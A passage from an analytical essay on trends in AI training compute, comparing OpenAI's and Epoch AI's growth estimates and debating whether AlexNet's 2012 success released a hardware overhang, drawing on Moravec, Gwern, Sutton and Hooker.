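|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2009 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
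| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The studies report similar growth rates for training compute before deep learning but very different rates afterward. Over five years, the faster of the later rates multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the slower by about 1,500.

Sample size explains little of this difference. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they had 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, or growth of 9.5 times per year. The 95% interval was wide, from 2.8 to 6.2 months (about 20 times per year down to four), so OpenAI's period was too short to rule out the slower rate.

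The choice of period and the outliers explain more. After removing the seven systems they classed as large-scale, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 4.5 months for the same years. They also got 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022, with all systems included. Both doubling times are shorter than the 5.7 months they found for the decade as a whole. This is possible because the first trend line ends at 10^21 FLOP, pulled up by a few very large runs, and the second starts lower, at 5 × 10^19.

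Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of this. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for ordinary systems and one for a few projects with exceptional budgets. They prefer the second reading because it fits the years after 2017 better and because spending on the largest projects rose so abruptly. Another point in its favour is that the last system on OpenAI's chart played Go, and games are the one area where they found no consistent trend. Compute doubled about every six months in vision and about every five months in language.

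A fit to a handful of well-known systems shows how much depends on the ends of the period. The figures for the first and last come from Epoch AI, and the others from OpenAI and Carey:

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins language model | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| VGG, an image network | September 2014 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
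| Xception, an image network | October 2016 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3, a language model | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the four systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero comes close to OpenAI's result. Small changes to the list then alter it a good deal:

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
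| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| The same, with the 2010 language model added | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| The same, without AlexNet | 2.9 months | 18 times |
| The same, without AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 months | 5.4 times |
| The same, with GPT-3 added | 4.4 months | 6.7 times |

The points at the ends affect the slope most because a line can tilt around its middle. A single high value at the end makes the line steeper, while the same value in the middle mainly moves it upwards. Larger samples reduce this effect, but it still accounts for much of the difference between OpenAI's estimate and that of Sevilla and colleagues.

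AlphaGo Zero is a particularly awkward last point because it is unclear which computation to count. The system used most of its computation to play games against itself, which produced its training data. Epoch AI's list gives it only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure, probably because it counts the weight updates but not the games. With Epoch AI's value, the four-system fit gives growth of 4.5 times per year, and the rise since AlexNet shrinks from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold.

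### Early criticism of the trend

Carey calculated within two months of OpenAI's analysis that the growth could not last. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold each year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. At that pace, a single project would cost $20 billion in about four years, as much as the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and $200 billion in five or six years, or 1% of American GDP. Carey gave the trend ten years at most, even if hardware unexpectedly improved a thousandfold.

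This has held up well. At OpenAI's rate, the largest training run would have needed about 3 × 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025. The largest run that Epoch AI names, for xAI's Grok 4, released at about that time, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The projection is more than 50,000 times too high.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, accepted the trend but objected to the conclusion people drew from it. OpenAI had presented fast growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel argued that if researchers had been using far more computation than anyone realised, each unit had contributed less to progress than people thought. Observers treat similar figures as bad news in drug development, where spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has not. Garfinkel also pointed out that the chart covers only the projects with the most resources, so it may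 be a poor guide to what a typical talented researcher could do.

By 2021 the trend seemed to have stopped. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Continuing the trend would have required a run with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion.

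Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's line no longer predicted anything, but the apparent standstill depends on AlphaGo Zero as much as the earlier boom did. AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that growth looks extremely fast over a period that ends with it and very slow over one that starts with it. Compute rose only about 1.9-fold in the more than two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it grew almost sixfold a year between AlexNet and GPT-3.

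### The growth rates and start dates in use today

For this reason, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (May 2024) left out AlphaGo Zero and a related system when it looked for changes in the growth of the largest training runs. Compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew by a factor of 5.3 per year from 2010 to 2024, but slowed to about 4.2 per year after 2018. Including the two Go systems would have lowered the later rate to 3.3. For notable models of every size, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 per year, and a constant rate from 2010 fitted the data about as well as any trend with a break.

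Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the latest estimate. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models in general, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4 times per year since 2010. Neither estimate starts in 2012, and both rates are less than half of OpenAI's.

Stanford's AI Index has also moved away from 2012 as a starting point. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) gives a doubling time of about five months for the training compute of notable models. The main chart of training compute in the 2026 edition uses Epoch AI's data, starts in 2003 and marks no break in 2012. That edition's charts of dataset size and training time start in 2010, and AlexNet is among the few systems labeled on them.

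### What a change of slope can show about causes

The computation in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. A steeper line can therefore mean that chips began to improve faster or that people began to spend more. Only faster improvement in chips would support the view that cheap hardware set off the boom.

Price data suggest that the growth in training compute came mainly from higher spending. By the figures Carey used, the computation a dollar could buy grew 1.2 to 1.8 times per year, and the slower rate applied around AlexNet and afterwards. Training compute grew about 4.4 times per year, so bigger budgets and longer runs must have accounted for the remaining factor of 2.5 to 3.6. If anything, chips were improving more slowly than before when the training compute trend line became steeper.

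OpenAI also concluded that, although better chips had contributed, the growth came primarily from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. According to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, budgets were roughly stable before 2012 and began to rise exponentially that year. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending, and its *Data on AI Models* reports that the main factor since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in each training cluster. In its current figures, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 per year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in compute.

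The most natural explanation for this spending is that deep learning had started to work. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards that cost at most about $1,000, and five years later DeepMind used hardware worth as much as $35 million while developing AlphaGo Zero. Companies had little reason to pay for such machines before they saw what a neural network could do. If so, the steep growth after 2012 was largely an effect of AlexNet's success and similar results, so it isn't evidence of what caused them.

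Laboratories kept spending more on compute partly because it kept helping. OpenAI noted that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. This supports the claim that convolutional networks could make good use of extra computation, which helps explain why AlexNet beat its rivals, but not why nobody had built it earlier.

If the line became steeper in 2010, AlexNet cannot have started the change. The early successes in speech recognition might have, or the move from CPUs to GPUs after CUDA appeared. Each laboratory would gain from that move only once, which would normally produce a jump in the line. But if laboratories switched in different years, the average would climb steeply for a while and then return to its old pace. For the first two or three years, this would look the same as a permanent change of slope. Seven systems from 2010 and 2011 are not enough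 to tell these possibilities apart.

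## Was 2012 the release of an overhang?

An overhang is computation that people could have used but didn't, so charts of the compute used for training cannot show one directly. Whether AlexNet released one depends on which computers were fast enough before 2012, who could afford them, and what kept those people from getting the same result sooner.

### From running AI to training it

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" in a 2012 book chapter on the possible arrival of human-level AI. Computers might keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remained hard to write, so whoever finally wrote it would have enough cheap hardware to run a great many copies. Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in much the same way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

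The meaning has since broadened. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The matching entry on LessWrong, a related site, lists a post titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*. On LessWrong, to taboo a word means to argue without using it, usually because people use it in different senses.

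The original idea of an overhang was about hardware for running finished software, while the dispute over 2012 is about hardware for training. A Pentium 4 from 2005 could have classified a photograph with the finished AlexNet in about two seconds, but would have needed 17 years to train it. So there was already a large overhang in the original sense in 2005, but it is much less clear that there was one for training.

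In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applied the term "overhang" to the beginnings of deep learning. He attributed the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who explained in 1998, without using the term, why fast computers would exist long before AI researchers could use them.

The idea that 2012 released an overhang combines three claims: unused computing power existed, the people who would have used it could afford it, and a single missing piece, once supplied, let them use it. The computing power existed, since an American weapons laboratory had a fast enough supercomputer in 1997. The other two claims are harder to establish.

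### Why AI researchers had slow computers

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster machines. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because researchers were buying cheaper and cheaper computers:

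| Period | Computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | Under 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-6 and similar | A few million dollars | Under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding shrank in the 1970s, and when it recovered, more research groups had to share it. The computing power available to each program started to double every year only after 1990, when prices could hardly fall further. It reached about 500 MIPS by 1998.

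By then the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, but Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of real humans. Physicists needed the machines for simulations that nothing cheaper could do.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to anyone in the field. If it depended on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had used a supercomputer, and Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a parallel computer built by Thinking Machines.

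Moravec replied that the few million dollars spent on AI computers over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Several AI laboratories did have a Connection Machine, but these machines got very little use because they were so hard to use well. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors exchanged data so slowly, and his desktop workstation could do 20.

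He also mentioned that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations for weeks over the holidays. Researchers could use this spare capacity for free. But 30 machines of 500 MIPS each would have needed about a year to train AlexNet, even if every instruction had done useful arithmetic and the machines had exchanged data instantly. The computing power available to AI researchers in the 1990s was too small.

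Moravec answered Hanson's proposal with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would achieve human-level AI in 20 years. If the same budget paid for ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be fast enough in 14 years. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model still did not include how many trials were needed or how much each would cost.

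Gwern misleadingly lists Moravec among the "diehard connectionists", people who believed in neural networks when almost nobody else did. In the same exchange, Moravec wrote that learning systems more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He expected cheap computers to revive AI, but did not expect neural networks to be the method that benefited.

### Gwern's argument about failed trials

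In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, an undated draft for his 2019 newsletter, Gwern asks why he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore neural networks. He first argues that someone with the right techniques could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years before anyone had suitable gaming cards, and that those successes would have justified spending on bigger machines and datasets.

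The hardware record supports this on computing power. But photographs would have been hard to collect in 1997, before Flickr existed, so the prototypes would have had to be less ambitious than AlexNet.

But nobody knew the right techniques. According to Gwern, finding them required many failed prototypes, and no one would pay for a long series of failures on a supercomputer. He calls this a Catch-22. Researchers could find the techniques only once trials were cheap enough to run with almost no funding.

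A simple formula supplies what Hanson found missing from Moravec's model:

cost of the search = number of trials × FLOP per trial × price per FLOP

Suppose that finding a working design takes 100 full-sized trials. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, as Cireşan's group estimated, a laboratory can afford the whole search seven to ten years after it can afford one trial. Gwern's overhang amounts to this interval, when the laboratory could pay for the successful run but does not know which design would work.

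Before AlexNet the gap was probably shorter, because CUDA made graphics cards usable so suddenly. A card from 2005 would have needed 11 years for one training run of AlexNet's size, while a GTX 280, which researchers were using by 2009, could have completed about two dozen such runs a year. ReLUs were shown to work on photographs in 2010 and dropout in 2012, which fits the idea that researchers find good methods after experiments become quick to run.

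Many of the experiments behind the methods used in 2012 were small. Nair and Hinton tested ReLUs on images 32 pixels square, and dropout improved results even on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers could learn from such experiments, so they did not necessarily have to wait until large ones were nearly free.

Gwern gave a partial answer to this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that small differences in a network's settings can decide whether it works at all, so someone who can do only a few runs will usually see a failure and give up. Cireşan's group saw a mild form of this when a hundred runs of one network gave uneven results.

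Gwern also said that researchers often had the right idea but couldn't tell. His example is the residual network, the very deep design that became famous in 2015. He says that somebody published a working version in 1988, but its scale was too small for practical use and people forgot it. If he is right, researchers needed cheap computing power less to invent methods than to pick out the good ones.

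### Why general methods look worst on slow computers

The other half of Gwern's argument concerns competition between methods. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers can get better results by building in what they already know about the problem than by using a method that learns nearly everything from data. The learning method therefore attracts little research, and the lack of research keeps it looking bad. He calls this an "epistemic trap", which lasts until a single GPU is enough to try out ideas and break records.

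In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He blamed the habit of treating the available computing power as fixed. Built-in knowledge helps within a typical research project, he argued, but over a slightly longer period computers become so much faster that methods able to use the extra speed do better. His examples of discarded vision methods include SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing small patches of an image.

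The ImageNet contest fits this fairly well. By 2012, the strongest teams using hand-designed features seemed to be nearing a limit. But AlexNet was not purely general, because its designers built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture and that its mirror image is usually the same kind of object. Fully connected networks, which assume less, misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs at a time when convolutional networks misclassified about a fifth.

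Banks used convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, so these networks did not have the "track record of being useless" that Gwern attributes to neural networks. His argument may still hold for photographs.

Sutton's lesson explains why the winning method changed, but not why the new one won by so much. If researchers had tested both approaches on photographs every year, they would have seen convolutional networks catch up and then move slightly ahead. A lead of about ten percentage points suggests either that few people were testing convolutional networks when the two approaches were level, or that training methods improved abruptly. There is evidence for both. LeCun could not persuade his students to enter the contest, and an early relative of AlexNet was slightly worse than the best Fisher vector system until the Toronto group added dropout.

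Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* emphasises the type of computer more than its speed. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built special machines for AI, but most suited programs that manipulate logical statements. A few groups designed chips for neural networks, including one in 1991, but each new version needed custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Moravec had seen the same thing happen in robotics, where special machines for vision took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

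Software was also a problem. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to write. Torch, an early software library for neural networks, appeared only in 2002.

Hooker's account implies a smaller overhang than Gwern's, although the two are often grouped together because both writers blame hardware for the delay. If ordinary processors were unsuited to neural networks, the world's growing stock of them was of no use, and usable hardware began to accumulate only when people could program graphics cards to train networks. Hooker goes too far in saying that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors. Hinton's group trained one with three hidden layers in 2006, and Google trained one with nine layers in 2012.

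### Testing the overhang against a just-in-time account

The main alternative is that AlexNet appeared about as soon as it could have. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy wrote that computing infrastructure and software had limited deep learning for decades. A reply to his post compares this with James Watt's improved steam engine, which lost pressure until John Wilkinson's cannon-boring technique made it possible to produce cylinders that fitted the piston closely. On this view, there was no stock of unused resources before 2012 because a necessary part was still missing.

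The two accounts predict different things:

| | Overhang | Just in time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the success | Affordable chips and data lie unused for years | Something essential is still missing |
| The success itself | A sudden jump in results | Soon after the last input arrives |
| Afterwards | Fast growth using hardware that already exists | Growth at roughly the pace of new hardware |

How long resources lay unused depends on which input one counts from:

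| Input | Available | Time until AlexNet won |
|---|---|---|
| A fast enough supercomputer | 1997 | 15 years |
| CUDA | 2007 | 5 years |
| The GTX 280 in neural network research | 2009 | 3 years |
| First version of ImageNet | 2009 | 3 years |
| The contest's training images | 2010 | 2 years |
| The GTX 580 | 2010 | 2 years |
| A published description of dropout | July 2012 | 3 months |

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the GTX 580's launch price as $500 and estimates that a computer with two of them would have cost about $1,500 to build in 2012. A laboratory could therefore have had both the ImageNet photographs and two suitable cards in 2010, with the cards costing about $1,000.

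Some affordable resources did lie idle, as an overhang requires, because few researchers tried to use them. But this lasted only two or three years, not much longer than a small team needs to write fast GPU code and find a good design for a new kind of problem. A supporter of the just-in-time account could fairly say that such work normally takes that long.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton developed dropout with two colleagues and used it in AlexNet, which won the contest within a few months. Counting dropout as the last input would make the just-in-time account look even stronger. But if a team's own discoveries count as inputs, almost any success will appear to come soon after the last input arrived, and the account becomes nearly impossible to refute.

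The size of AlexNet's lead is better evidence for an overhang. AlexNet beat the best Fisher vector result by more than three times the margin by which that result had beaten the 2010 winner. But if affordable graphics cards released an overhang, one might expect a jump in speech recognition too, because its labelled recordings were much older. The first successful deep network for speech recognition, trained on GPUs in 2009, brought only a small improvement. Part of the jump in vision probably came from dropout and a newer generation of cards, which the speech researchers didn't have in 2009.

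Fast growth after 2012 is easy to find but hard to interpret. Xception, an image network from October 2016, ran on 60 GPUs for 30 days, according to OpenAI, while AlexNet ran on two for five and a half. Each of the newer GPUs was 5.4 times as fast. The increase in training compute over those four years therefore breaks down as:

30 times as many chips × 5.4 times the speed × 5.5 times as long ≈ 890

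Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which people could in principle have started doing in 2012. This fits the overhang prediction better than growth at the pace of new hardware would. But someone had to buy the extra chips and write software to make them work together, and both became much easier to justify after AlexNet. The same spending could therefore have followed even if deep learning's success had not been delayed.

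### Whether the idle hardware was usable

Gwern's explanation of the delay makes his term "overhang" hard to apply to the supercomputers of the 1990s. If nobody could find the right techniques until trials were nearly free, nobody could have used those machines successfully for deep learning, however fast they were.

Gwern could reply that an overhang should be measured when the method finally works, by how much more hardware people can apply to it at once. By this measure, the overhang in 2012 was large, since Google already had a cluster far more powerful than Krizhevsky's two GPUs. This is close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon meant, because their overhang also becomes usable only when the software arrives.

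That is a reasonable use of the word, but a large stock of hardware in 2012 helps to explain why image recognition improved so quickly afterwards, not why the method first worked that year. In Gwern's argument, the timing of that first success depends on the price of a trial.

The objection is also weakened because some important techniques did not need quick trials. Momentum had been known since 1964, and anyone could have thought of shifting the training images by a pixel. To the extent that researchers could have found a better recipe on slower machines, some of the computers of the early 2000s were usable and went to waste. Gwern disagrees, saying there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks win decades earlier, and that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s or convolutions in the 1970s would have changed little.

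Computer chess is a useful comparison. Moravec reports that IBM, Cray, Intel and others had lent their best machines to chess programmers since 1960 because winning brought so much publicity. With that help, the ratings of chess programs rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. This agrees with Gwern's claim that neural networks would have improved gradually if people had known what to do. It also suggests that a field can escape the trap by finding a sponsor, which would make the trap less inevitable than Gwern says. The comparison is imperfect because a faster computer made a chess program play better almost immediately, while a company that lent a supercomputer to neural network researchers in 1990 might have got only failed experiments for years.

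### Whether belief was the missing piece

Sutskever has given a different answer. In a passage that *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, he says that the ideas already existed but neural networks lacked labelled data, computing power and then "conviction" that combining them would work. He calls conviction the missing piece. If he is right, the overhang was a promising approach that few people took seriously. LeCun's surprise at how late the revolution came fits this explanation.

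Moravec thought AI researchers used slow computers more because of money than because they doubted the need for powerful ones. He told Hanson that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had taught generations of students that powerful computers were unnecessary, but he called this a minor reason.

Gwern replies that people had good reason not to believe. He told Patel that when he read Moravec in the mid-2000s, he thought it "ludicrous" that a fast enough computer would somehow produce the right algorithm. He took the idea more seriously after DanNet and AlexNet, but needed years of further results to be convinced. In his 2019 draft he asks which graph should have persuaded a sceptic in the 1990s, and says he can't remember seeing any chart of neural networks' performance over time. Without one, arguments that relied on future computers sounded like wishful thinking.

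This is a good defence of the sceptics of 1998 but a weaker defence of the sceptics of 2011, because by then deep networks had improved speech recognition and DanNet had won several image-recognition contests. Success also didn't require the whole field to believe in deep networks. One team with two gaming cards was enough, and Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever had never needed persuading. Widespread doubt can explain why so few teams tried, but even the believers lacked suitable hardware until about 2009 and the contest's photographs until 2010.
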